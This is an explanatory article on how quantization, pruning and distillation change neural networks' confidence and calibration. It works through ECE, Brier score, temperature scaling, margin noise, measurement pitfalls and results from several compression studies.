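# Calibration and confidence of pruned, quantized and distilled models

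## What is calibration, and how do the three ways of compressing a model work?

A neural network that classifies images or answers multiple-choice questions computes a probability for each option and gives the most probable one as its answer. The probability of that answer is the model's confidence. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Calibration matters when a person or another program uses the probability as well as the answer.

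Large networks need a lot of memory and computation, so developers often compress them before using them. Quantization stores the network's numbers in fewer bits, pruning removes parts of the network, and distillation trains a smaller network to imitate the larger one. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues noted in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) that developers mostly judge the result by its accuracy, the share of benchmark questions it gets right. Accuracy depends only on which option gets the highest probability, so it can stay the same even when the probabilities change a lot.

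### From scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier gives every option a raw score, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ options into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Taking exponentials makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one. Logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1 become probabilities of about 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, so the confidence is 64%. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding the same number to every logit doesn't change them. The margin is the gap between the top option's logit and the runner-up's. Here it is 1, so the top option is $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as probable as the second.

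A language model does the same over a far larger set of options. At each step it gives a logit to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns the logits into the probability that each token comes next. Confidence is easy to read off when the whole answer is a single token. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) treats the probabilities of A, B, C and D after a multiple-choice question as the model's prediction. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each option by the probability the model gives to its text, then applies the softmax to those scores. Confidence is harder to measure for free-form answers, because different strings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", can mean the same thing. For free-form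 answers, Nakkiran and colleagues sample many answers, group them by meaning and use the largest group's share as the confidence.

### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote perfect calibration as a condition on every confidence level $p$ between 0 and 1:

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

No finite set of answers can test this at every $p$, since hardly any two answers share exactly the same confidence. Researchers therefore sort answers into groups of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the accuracy there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. With $n$ answers in groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

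$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. A developer compresses the model and asks the smaller version the same questions. It gives 70 answers with 95% confidence and 30 with 60% confidence.

| Model | Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy in group | Share of ECE |
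|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 6 points |
| Original | 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |
| Compressed | 95% | 70 | 52 | 74.3% | 14.5 points |
| Compressed | 60% | 30 | 20 | 66.7% | 2 points |

Both models get 72 answers right. The original has an ECE of 6%, and the compressed model has an ECE of 16.5%. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and the compressed model is overconfident on the 70 answers and slightly underconfident on the 30. ECE is also subject to sampling error, because small groups show gaps by chance.

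Guo and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a diagnostic system that passes its doubtful cases to a doctor, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) uses the same example. Suppose the system passes on any case where its confidence is below 80%. With the original model, it handles 60 cases automatically and gets 12 wrong. With the compressed model, it handles 70 and gets 18 wrong, although a confidence of 95% would suggest three or four errors. The doctor sees fewer cases and 50% more errors get through, which the accuracy figure doesn't show.

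Two other measures score each prediction separately and need no groups. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Log loss, which most classifiers are also trained to minimise, is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the true outcome. Confident errors raise it sharply. A probability of 50% on the true outcome gives a loss of 0.69, while 1% gives 4.6. If the forecast in the example is "this answer is right", compression raises the Brier score from 0.198 to 0.232 and the log loss from 0.60 to 0.76.

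Low calibration error alone does not make confidence useful. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a model that outputs 50% for every picture in a set that is half dogs and half cats. The model is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help tell the two apart. It lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is commonly measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. In the worked example, AUROC falls from 0.62 to 0.54, so the compressed model has lost some discrimination as well as calibration. The Brier score reflects both kinds of loss because, as Kumar and colleagues note, it is the sum of the squared calibration error and a term for how informative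 the probabilities are.

### Temperature scaling

The standard repair for bad calibration is to divide all logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 shrinks every gap between logits and lowers confidence, and a $T$ below 1 does the reverse. With the logits 2, 1, 0 and −1 from above, $T = 2$ lowers confidence from 64% to 46%, and $T = 0.5$ raises it to 86%. The answer stays the same because dividing the logits by a positive number preserves their order, and so does the softmax. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that among all corrections that apply a linear transformation to the logits, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes an answer.

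To find $T$, a developer picks the value with the lowest log loss on labelled examples that the model did not see in training. The search is easy, and Mattei and Loureiro show that there is exactly one best value as long as the model gets at least one of the examples wrong. If it gets none wrong, the log loss keeps falling as $T$ shrinks towards zero, so fitting $T$ on too few examples can make a model more overconfident.

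A single temperature $T$ cannot correct both errors of the compressed model in the example, which is too confident at 95% and not confident enough at 60%. A $T$ above 1 would lower the confidence of the 95% answers, but it would push the 60% answers further below their actual accuracy of 67%. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (Shihab, Habib and Mondal, 2026) makes the related point that a temperature can shift overall confidence but cannot restore discrimination between particular options once compression has removed it.

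### How well calibrated are uncompressed models?

Modern work on calibration dates from 2017, when Guo and colleagues found that the large networks of that time were overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a 5-layer network of an older design had an ECE of 4.85%. A 110-layer network was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.53%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.26%. Without temperature scaling, ECE was between 4% and 10% for most of their networks and datasets. They suggested that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the log loss by raising confidence, and that accuracy on new images does not match this extra confidence. They said they could not claim causality.

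Later image models broke the pattern. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models and found that some of the newest families, including vision transformers, were both highly accurate and well calibrated. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that recent networks such as ConvNeXt were underconfident rather than overconfident on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt had an ECE of 9.4%, against 3.8% for an older and less accurate vision transformer. They also warn that results on such web photographs carry over poorly to medical images.

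A language model's calibration depends heavily on its stage of training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are mostly well calibrated, but lose that calibration after instruction tuning by reinforcement learning. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The smaller Qwen3 model, with 4 billion parameters, had an ECE of 0.04 in its base version and 0.24 as a tuned chat model. (Their ECE covers the probabilities of all four options, so it is not comparable with the figures for image networks.) A model's starting calibration matters for compression because a method that lowers confidence may improve the calibration of an overconfident chat model but worsen that of an underconfident image classifier.

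### Quantization, pruning and distillation

Quantization rounds numbers to a coarse grid. With $b$ bits the grid has $2^b$ points, which is 256 for 8 bits and 16 for 4. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) writes this as $\hat{x} = s \cdot \Pi(x/s)$, where $s$ is the step between grid points, also called the scale, and $\Pi$ picks the nearest allowed integer. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 is stored as the integer 2 and restored as 0.2. The rounding error depends heavily on how many weights share one scale. Suppose the allowed integers run from −7 to 7. If all weights lie between −0.07 and 0.07, a step of 0.01 is enough to cover them. Adding a single weight of 0.7 raises the necessary step to 0.1, and every weight between −0.05 and 0.05 then rounds to zero. A developer can use one scale for a whole tensor (a full table of weights), one for each channel (the weights that feed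 a single output), or one for each small group. Dutta and colleagues used groups of 128 weights for two of their methods. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, describe blocks of 32, and newer formats that also keep the most sensitive parts of the network at higher precision.

Post-training quantization works on a finished model without retraining it, often with the help of a tuning sample, a small set of texts or images that the developer runs through the network. In the simplest case, the developer uses the sample to measure how large the activations become. Activations are the intermediate values that a network computes for each input, and they need their own scales if the method rounds them too. Kuang and Wong (2023), in *On Calibration of Modern Quantized Efficient Neural Networks*, set these ranges with 1,024 training images, using one scale per channel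 for weights and one per tensor for activations. GPTQ, a common method for language models, relies on the sample more heavily, choosing the rounded weights so that each layer's output on the sample stays close to the original output. As Yang and colleagues point out, the sample therefore determines which kinds of input the quantizer represents accurately. In one case that *UniComp* (2026) reports, replacing the default sample with mathematics and reasoning problems lowered a quantized model's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday sentence completion, from 79.55 to 54.57.

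Pruning deletes parts of a network or sets them to zero. Some methods remove individual weights, and the share of weights at zero is called the sparsity. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda also considers the strength of the activations that reach each weight, so it can keep a small weight that receives strong activations. SparseGPT removes weights while keeping the error in each layer's output low. Other methods remove larger units, such as entire layers or attention heads, the parallel components a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. Dutta and colleagues tested language models without their last few layers, and *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) studies the removal of whole attention layers.

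Distillation builds a new network. A large model, the teacher, computes probabilities for a set of inputs, and the smaller student trains to reproduce them. A teacher output of 90% cat, 9% dog and 1% lorry carries more information than the bare label "cat". The training loss measures the distance between the teacher's probabilities $p_i$ and the student's $q_i$, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two agree exactly:

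$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) describe the usual recipe in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, which combines this loss with the ordinary log loss on the true labels. The recipe also divides the logits of both networks by a temperature during training, so that the teacher's small probabilities count for more. Temperature scaling uses the same formula but fits the temperature to make confidence match accuracy, whereas in distillation the developer chooses it by hand to shape what the student learns.

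### Correct confidence and unchanged confidence

Studies of compression often mix calibration and fidelity. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Fidelity is how closely the compressed model reproduces the original's answers and probabilities, whether or not these are correct. In the worked example, the original gave 60 answers at 90% confidence and got 80% of them right. A compressed model that gave those same answers at 80% confidence would be perfectly calibrated on them but have poor fidelity. If it kept the 90% confidence instead, its fidelity would be perfect, but it would be overconfident by the same 10 points as the original.

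Fidelity is easier to measure because it requires only the outputs of both models, not the correct answers. One measure is the share of questions on which the two models agree. Others, such as KL divergence, compare their full probabilities. Qamar and colleagues use the total variation distance, the fraction of probability that would have to move to turn one set of probabilities into the other. When the language model Teuken-7B was compressed to 4 bits, its accuracy on questions about everyday physics fell only from 68.9% to 68.7%, but the distance between the two versions was 56%. That figure covers the model's whole vocabulary, so the shift among the possible answers may well be smaller. Qamar and colleagues state that such distances do not establish calibration.

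*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with high fidelity, meaning their probabilities stayed close to the original's, also kept their benchmark scores, but that a model could keep its scores without high fidelity. A distilled model can also perform well despite low fidelity. Stanton and colleagues trained students with the same design as their teachers, and some came out more accurate than the teacher, which is possible only if the student fails to copy it. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak relation between a distilled language model's performance and its agreement with its teacher.

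Whether fidelity or calibration matters depends on how the model is used. A hospital that has tested the original model and set its referral threshold on that model's confidence needs fidelity. Yang and colleagues describe a model that assigns 51% and 49% to two options, and a quantized copy that assigns them 95% and 5%. The answer is the same, but a case that used to go to a person no longer does. A doctor who reads "90%" on a screen and has never seen the original needs calibration, which compression does not always worsen. When Yang and colleagues quantized eight language models to 4 bits with GPTQ, using ordinary web text as the tuning sample, ECE rose in 65% of the combinations of model and benchmark and stayed level or fell in the rest.

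## How can compression change confidence while the answers stay the same?

Compression shifts all of a model's logits a little. Many of those shifts are too small to change which option scores highest, but almost any of them changes the model's confidence.

### When an answer flips

Yang and colleagues give the condition for a flip in two parts. Let $i$ be the original model's top option, $j$ the runner-up and $\gamma$ the margin between them, and let $\Delta_k$ be the amount by which quantization changes the score of option $k$. The runner-up overtakes the top option exactly when

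$$\Delta_j - \Delta_i > \gamma$$

The answer cannot change if every score changes by less than half the margin ($|\Delta_k| < \gamma/2$ for all $k$). The top option then loses less than half the margin and any other option gains less than half, so the gap can't close. Larger changes may also leave the answer unchanged if they move all the scores by similar amounts. The argument isn't specific to quantization, so it holds for pruning too.

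The earlier logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1 have a margin of 1 and give a confidence of 64%. Changing each logit by 0.4 can't flip the answer, because the margin shrinks by at most 0.8. But if the top logit rises by 0.4 and the others fall by 0.4, confidence rises to 80%, and the opposite changes lower it to 45%.

In a hypothetical example from Yang and colleagues, the probabilities of two options change from 51% and 49% to 95% and 5%, which raises the log-odds margin from 0.04 to 2.94. The same shift in the opposite direction would have flipped the answer and given the other option 95%. Comparing only the answers would detect the flip but miss the change in confidence. Yang and colleagues also measured this effect in eight language models. Across ten ways of quantizing them to 4 bits, the gap between the top two probabilities moved by 0.14 to 0.19 on average.

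The effect on calibration depends on how the margins change. Compression can add noise, which raises some margins and lowers others, or it can change the scale, which shrinks or stretches all the margins together.

### Noise on the margin

Rounding errors affect each input differently, so *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), a study of quantized language-model agents, treats them as random noise on the margin, with an average of roughly zero. This noise affects calibration even though it raises confidence as often as it lowers it, and a made-up example shows why.

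Suppose a perfectly calibrated model chooses between options A and B. When its margin for A is $m$, A is right with probability $1/(1+e^{-m})$. Over many questions, the margins are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, where a negative margin favours B. Compression adds independent normal noise with standard deviation 1 to each margin. On one question, the compressed model has a margin of 2 for A, so its confidence in A is 88%.

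How often is A right in such cases? That depends on the original margin, which was probably smaller than 2. Original margins of 1 are 2.7 times as common as margins of 3, and the noise is as likely to add 1 as to subtract 1. The usual rule for combining two normal distributions gives the original margin a mean of $2 \times 4/(4+1) = 1.6$ and a variance of $4 \times 1/(4+1) = 0.8$. The chance that A is right is the average of $1/(1+e^{-m})$ over that distribution:

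$$P(\text{A is right}) \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.6/\sqrt{1+0.8\pi/8}}} \approx 0.80$$

This average has no exact formula, so the approximation replaces the logistic curve with a normal curve of similar shape. The compressed model is right about 80% of the time at 88% confidence, so the noise has made it overconfident. The exponent in the formula is 1.40, which is the compressed model's margin of 2 divided by 1.43. The divisor is the same for every margin, so temperature scaling with $T$ of about 1.4 would calibrate the whole model.

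Over all questions in the example, about 15% of the answers flip. Accuracy falls from 78% to 74%, while average confidence rises from 78% to 79%. Temperature scaling would lower average confidence to 74% but would not recover the lost accuracy.

The result depends on small margins being more common than large ones. Suppose instead that the original model had a margin of 3 on every question, and so 95% confidence. Noise that subtracts 2 from the margin would lower its confidence to 73%, and noise that adds 2 would raise it to 99%. The average confidence would be 86%, although the answers would still be right 95% of the time. So noise tends to make a model overconfident on questions where its margins are often small, but can make it underconfident on questions where they are large.

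### Is the damage from quantization really noise?

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested the noise account on reward models, which score a response so that a developer or a training program can pick the better of two. The margin is the difference between the two scores. If quantization adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, a decision with margin $m$ should flip with probability

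$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin equal to $\sigma$ gives a 16% chance of a flip, and a margin of twice $\sigma$ gives 2%.

Across 30 combinations of reward model and 4-bit quantizer, 89% to 100% of flips had an original margin below $2\sigma$. The formula predicted too many flips in every combination, typically by 20% to 45%, and Shewale and colleagues could not explain the excess. The formula did worse on ordinary language models that judge two responses by answering "A" or "B". For one of these models, it predicted flips in 24% of decisions, but 38% flipped. Many of those flips had margins of three to five times $\sigma$, where normally distributed noise would almost never cause a flip. The size of the noise is therefore a good guide to which decisions are at risk, but a normal distribution fits the noise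 only roughly.

The size of the noise relative to the margins matters more than its absolute size. In one family of reward models, the ratio of $\sigma$ to the standard deviation of the margins fell from 0.34 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.10 at 8 billion. The worked example uses a ratio of 0.5. Repeating that calculation with 0.34 gives a $T$ of about 1.2, and with 0.10 it gives 1.02, which is almost no correction. These values suggest that noise should damage the confidence of small models much more than that of large ones, but this is only an extrapolation, because Shewale and colleagues counted flips and did not measure the calibration of the reward models.

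There is similar evidence for the tokens that language models produce. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared 19 models with 802 copies that had been quantized, pruned or deliberately disturbed at random. Among tokens with small margins, compression pushed the margin down about as often as up (the median share pushed down was 50.4%). As a control, Felicio added plain random noise to the weights. At the same KL divergence from the original model, the compression methods moved these margins 0.92 to 1.01 times as far as the noise did.

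If noise from compression mostly changes answers when the top options are nearly tied, a flipped answer should usually go to an option that the original model almost chose. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* examined agents that sometimes call tools that do not exist. The failures after quantization had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the original models, and only 0.18% of them were new.

An earlier study, *Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment* (2024), found that 4-bit and 16-bit models gave nearly identical probabilities for most tokens, and that the most likely token changed where the top two probabilities were almost equal. The average gap between the top two probabilities was also narrower at 4 bits. Quantization could be systematically narrowing the gap, but noise could have the same effect, because it can lower a confidence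 near 100% much more than it can raise it.

Shewale and colleagues found that quantization shrank the margins in some cases. When they fitted a straight line relating the margins after quantization to those before, the slopes ranged from 0.62 to 1.03. The lowest slope came from simple rounding of the smallest model, while the 8-billion-parameter model had a slope of 1.00 under a better 4-bit format.

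### A change of scale

If compression multiplied every margin by the same factor and added no noise, no answer would change, but almost every confidence would. Halving the margins would have the same effect as temperature scaling with $T = 2$, so temperature scaling with $T = 0.5$ would reverse it. A real model comes close to this case.

Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, compressed Laya, a network with 421 million parameters and 28 layers. Laya reads a text, a question and a list of named options, then computes a probability for each option in a single pass. The version they studied most had trained on 2,818 synthetic cases, such as support tickets and reports of hardware failures. They tested it on three groups of items:

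| Test items | Number | Accuracy | Median margin | Share with margin below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight synthetic sets with the same kinds of options as in training | 1,221 | 88.0% | 5.7 | 4% |
| A synthetic set with 12 new options | 273 | 84.2% | 4.9 | 7% |
| Public benchmarks (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, MMLU, HellaSwag) | 800 | 36.8% | 0.7 | 59% |

Language models wrote and labelled the synthetic items, so accuracy on them means agreement with another model's labels. Counting flips needs no labels, since it only compares the compressed model's answers with the original's. Khan and Tiwari also reran the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and a different order of items. None of the 2,294 answers changed, so the flips they report come from compression, not from variation between runs.

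They then fitted a line to the synthetic items, modelling the margin after compression as a slope times the margin before, plus an offset. The scatter is the standard deviation of the after-compression margins around that line.

| Compression | Slope | Offset | Scatter | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit rounding | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| 6-bit rounding | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.43 | 1.5% |
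| 4-bit rounding | 1.01 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 5.4% |
| 3-bit rounding | 0.95 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 15.3% |
| Top 4 layers deleted | 1.00 | −1.31 | 0.94 | 0.4% |
| Top 8 layers deleted | 0.11 | −0.18 | 0.21 | 2.4% |
| 4 of 16 attention heads removed | 0.65 | −1.61 | 2.27 | 27.4% |

Khan and Tiwari tested a proposal by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama that quantization shrinks margins proportionally, and found no such shrinkage for Laya. The slope stayed close to 1 while the scatter grew with every bit removed, which is consistent with rounding adding noise. There was also a downward shift at 3 and 4 bits. Shewale and colleagues found slopes as low as 0.62, so whether rounding shrinks margins seems to depend on the model and the quantizer.

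Most of Laya's margins on these items are wide, so noise should lower its average confidence, as in the example where every margin was 3. Average confidence did fall with 4-bit rounding, from 92.3% to 90.4%. Laya was already overconfident, so this fall did not harm its calibration.

Deleting the top eight layers, by contrast, shrank the margins to about a ninth of their size (a slope of 0.11). A typical margin of 5.7 becomes $0.11 \times 5.7 - 0.18 \approx 0.45$. With two options, confidence falls from 99.7% to 61%, and with more options it would be lower still. Yet only 2.4% of the answers flipped, because the scatter shrank along with the margins. ECE rose from 5.9% to 55.5%, but Khan and Tiwari could remove most of this error with a single temperature of 0.09, close to the slope.

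The straight-line fits describe how confidence changes on typical items, but they predict flipped answers poorly when layers are deleted. After the deletion of four layers, an offset of −1.31 should have flipped every answer with a margin smaller than 1.31, and the fit predicted flips in 7.6% of cases. Only 0.4% flipped, so small margins must have shifted by much less than the line implies. For eight layers, the fit predicted 11.6%, but only 2.4% flipped.

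Deleting layers also does not always just rescale the margins. When Khan and Tiwari deleted six layers from a similar model with a different base network, 21.4% of its answers flipped, compared with 3.7% for Laya on the same items. Removing attention heads from Laya both shrank its margins and scattered them widely.

Total variation distance, the share of probability that moves between options, helps distinguish the two kinds of damage. Felicio found that the share of flipped tokens was close to the average total variation distance, with a median ratio of 1.05. For Laya on the familiar kinds of items, the median ratio was 0.92 with rounding but 0.07 with deleted layers. With eight layers deleted, 61% of the probability moved on the synthetic items. The share of flips therefore indicates fairly well how far rounding has moved a model's probabilities, but it can badly understate the change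 when layers are deleted.

### Why accuracy hides the damage

Accuracy may barely change even when answers flip. In one of Shewale and colleagues' tests, quantization changed 119 of a reward model's 2,985 decisions. Of these, 60 went from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell only from 88.41% to 88.38%.

*An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks* (Xia, Ha and colleagues, 2021) uses calibration to explain why quantization can change answers with little loss of accuracy. Answers with low confidence have small margins, so they flip first. They are also the most likely to be wrong already, and changing a wrong answer can't reduce accuracy. If a share $f$ of the answers flips, and the old answers were right with probability $a$ and the new ones with probability $b$, accuracy falls by $f(a-b)$. With 10% of answers flipped, $a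 = 40\%$ and $b = 30\%$, accuracy falls by one percentage point.

They tested this on image classifiers, mainly a 56-layer network on CIFAR-100 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet. They kept the activations at 8 bits and reduced the weights from 8 bits to 4. At first, mostly low-confidence answers changed, and the error rate rose by much less than the share of answers that changed. At lower precision, the noise also changed more confident answers, and errors rose faster.

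Later work supports this part of the argument. Khan and Tiwari compressed Laya in several ways and found that answers flipped on 23.4% of items in the lowest-confidence fifth, against 2.6% in the highest-confidence fifth. On average, 11.5% of wrong answers flipped, compared with 1.7% of right ones. Shewale and colleagues found that reward models reversed wrong decisions 1.5 to 3 times as often as right ones when the decisions were within $2\sigma$ of a tie. The higher flip rate among wrong answers helps to explain why Dutta and colleagues found, to their surprise, that about as many answers in quantized language models went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. One would expect more changes from right to wrong, because right answers usually outnumber wrong ones and a wrong answer has only one correct option to move to.

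When the noise is large, harmful and helpful changes no longer balance out. Simple 4-bit rounding of the smallest reward model made 258 decisions worse and 110 better, and accuracy fell by 5 points.

Xia and colleagues also drew the bolder conclusion that overconfidence may protect a network's accuracy under quantization. In an overconfident network, low-confidence answers are right even less often than their confidence suggests, so flipping them loses fewer correct answers. Correct answers tend to have high confidence, which makes them hard to flip. As evidence, they noted that errors rose faster in the ImageNet network, which was the better calibrated of the two.

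The claim that high confidence protects answers is much less secure, because confidence can't protect an answer by itself. Doubling all the logits at the output would make a network more confident, but it would also double the noise from earlier layers, and the same answers would flip. An answer is protected only when the gap between its logit and the next highest is large compared with the noise. Xia and colleagues accept that temperature scaling after training makes no difference here, and they limit their concern to methods that improve calibration during training. But they did not test networks trained with those methods or measure the noise in the logits. Their two main networks also differed in design and dataset, so calibration may not be why one lost accuracy faster. Underconfident networks such as ConvNeXt would make a better test. If the argument is right, they should lose more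 accuracy under quantization than equally accurate overconfident networks with the same amount of noise.

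## Which measurements can show that calibration has changed?

Compression studies usually compare a model's ECE before and after compression. This comparison can mislead because ECE can rise when calibration hasn't changed and fall when the model has become worse.

### Sampling error

Even a perfectly calibrated model has a measured ECE above zero. If it gives 50 answers at 70% confidence, it should get 35 right, but by chance it will often get 32 or 38, a gap of 6 points. ECE counts gaps in both directions as errors, so chance gaps in different groups add up instead of cancelling. For a perfectly calibrated model with $n$ answers in $M$ equal groups, the expected result is roughly

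$$\text{E}[\text{ECE}] \approx 0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{M}{n}}\;s$$

where $s$ is the average of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ over the groups' confidences $p$. With 500 questions in 10 groups, and confidences spread evenly from 50% to 100%, $s$ is 0.39 and sampling error alone produces an ECE of about 4.4 points. With 5,000 questions it is 1.4 points. The value also varies by about a point from one set of 500 questions to the next, so a one-point difference between models tested on different questions means very little.

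Sampling error can hide real damage too. If compression made this model overconfident by 2 points in every group, the ECE on 500 questions would rise by only about half a point on average. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated models whose true calibration error they knew. They needed more than 10,000 examples to detect an error of 2%, and with fewer than 500 they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. (Their version of ECE squares the gaps before averaging.)

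The original and compressed models may have different noise floors, where the noise floor is the ECE that chance alone would produce. *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026) points out that the floor depends on how a model's answers are spread over the confidence scale. $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is 0.22 at 95% confidence and 0.43 at 75%, so a model that becomes less confident can have about twice the floor. Minderer and colleagues derived a similar effect for accuracy, showing that lower accuracy increases the upward bias in models that are right more than half the time. Compression that lowers confidence and accuracy equally can therefore raise the measured ECE without changing the true one.

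A researcher can estimate the floor for each model. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *TypedBench*, keep the model's confidences but replace the real outcomes with random ones, so that an answer at 70% confidence has a 70% probability of counting as right. They repeat this 200 times and average the resulting ECEs. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE equal to this floor on average, but chance can raise it to about 1.5 times the floor. Khan and Tiwari did not estimate a floor for Laya, but the rise in ECE from 5.9% to 39.2% after they deleted six layers is far too large for sampling error to explain.

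### Choosing the groups

Grouping can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes a model that predicts an event with 25% probability in half of all cases and 75% in the other half. The event happens 50% of the time in each half, so every prediction is off by 25 points. If all the cases go into one group, the average prediction is 50%, which matches the event's frequency, and the ECE is zero.

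Using more groups exposes such errors but leaves fewer answers in each, which increases the noise. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) describes this trade-off. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) proves that, even as the amount of data grows, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model does not approach zero if the number of answers per group stays limited.

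Kumar and colleagues used this point to argue that temperature scaling and related methods are less calibrated than earlier studies reported. They recalibrated an ImageNet classifier with Platt scaling, a close relative of temperature scaling, and measured its calibration error on 25,000 images. The error appeared to be about 2% with the usual 15 groups, but at least twice as large with finer groups. Scaling methods produce a continuous range of confidences, so no finite number of groups is sure to reveal the whole error. Kumar and colleagues proposed fitting a scaling function, then replacing the outputs in each group with their average. The model then gives only a limited number of different confidences, so its true error can be measured.

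How the groups are divided matters as well as how many there are. Most studies divide the confidence scale into 15 groups of equal width. If a model is very confident, nearly all its answers fall in the top group and the others are almost empty. Groups with equal numbers of answers, often called adaptive bins, avoid this. Roelofs and colleagues found that these groups consistently gave less biased results. They also tested two refinements. Subtracting an estimate of the sampling error worked best for perfectly calibrated models. Adding groups while accuracy keeps rising from one group to the next worked best for models with realistic errors.

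These choices can change a study's conclusion. Roelofs and colleagues compared three recalibration methods on ten image classifiers. Standard ECE picked the same best method as their reference estimate for three of the classifiers, and the second refinement did so for seven. The problem also affects spoken confidence, where a model states a number in words. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU differed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 groups, because the model nearly always stated one of a few numbers, such as 95 or 100. If a change in ECE after compression disappears with a different grouping, it is weak evidence of a change in calibration.

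### When ECE falls but the model gets worse

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers at 95% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 50 at 65% confidence, of which 30 are right, so its ECE is 5%. After compression, it gives every answer at 70% confidence and gets 70 right. Its ECE falls to zero, but it makes more errors, and its confidence no longer helps distinguish them from correct answers. AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.50, and the Brier score rises from 0.168 to 0.210.

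The Brier score splits into three parts, which show where the loss comes from. If $a$ is the overall accuracy and $a_m$ and $c_m$ are the accuracy and confidence in group $m$, which holds a share $w_m$ of the answers, then

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_m w_m (c_m - a_m)^2 \;-\; \sum_m w_m (a_m - a)^2 \;+\; a(1-a)$$

as long as all answers in a group have the same confidence. The first term measures miscalibration, the second discrimination, and the third depends only on accuracy. In the example, better calibration lowers the Brier score by 0.0025, but lost discrimination and lost accuracy each raise it by 0.0225. A worse Brier score therefore doesn't prove that calibration has worsened, and a study needs to report the parts separately.

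In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested Clef-flash and Clef, two Cloudflare models with 9 and 27 billion parameters that choose among fixed options, on 31,275 public questions. They ran the unquantized models in three engines (the software that runs a model) and compared them with quantized versions in several number formats. Their Brier scores add up the errors on all the options, so they are higher than those in the example.

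| Version | 9B accuracy | 9B Brier | 9B ECE | 27B accuracy | 27B Brier | 27B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.2% | 0.2638 | 3.55% | 83.7% | 0.2344 | 2.52% |
| Original in vLLM | 82.2% | 0.2641 | 3.55% | 83.7% | 0.2343 | 2.51% |
| Original in llama.cpp | 82.2% | 0.2641 | 3.59% | 83.7% | 0.2344 | 2.55% |
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 82.2% | 0.2643 | 3.58% | 83.6% | 0.2347 | 2.55% |
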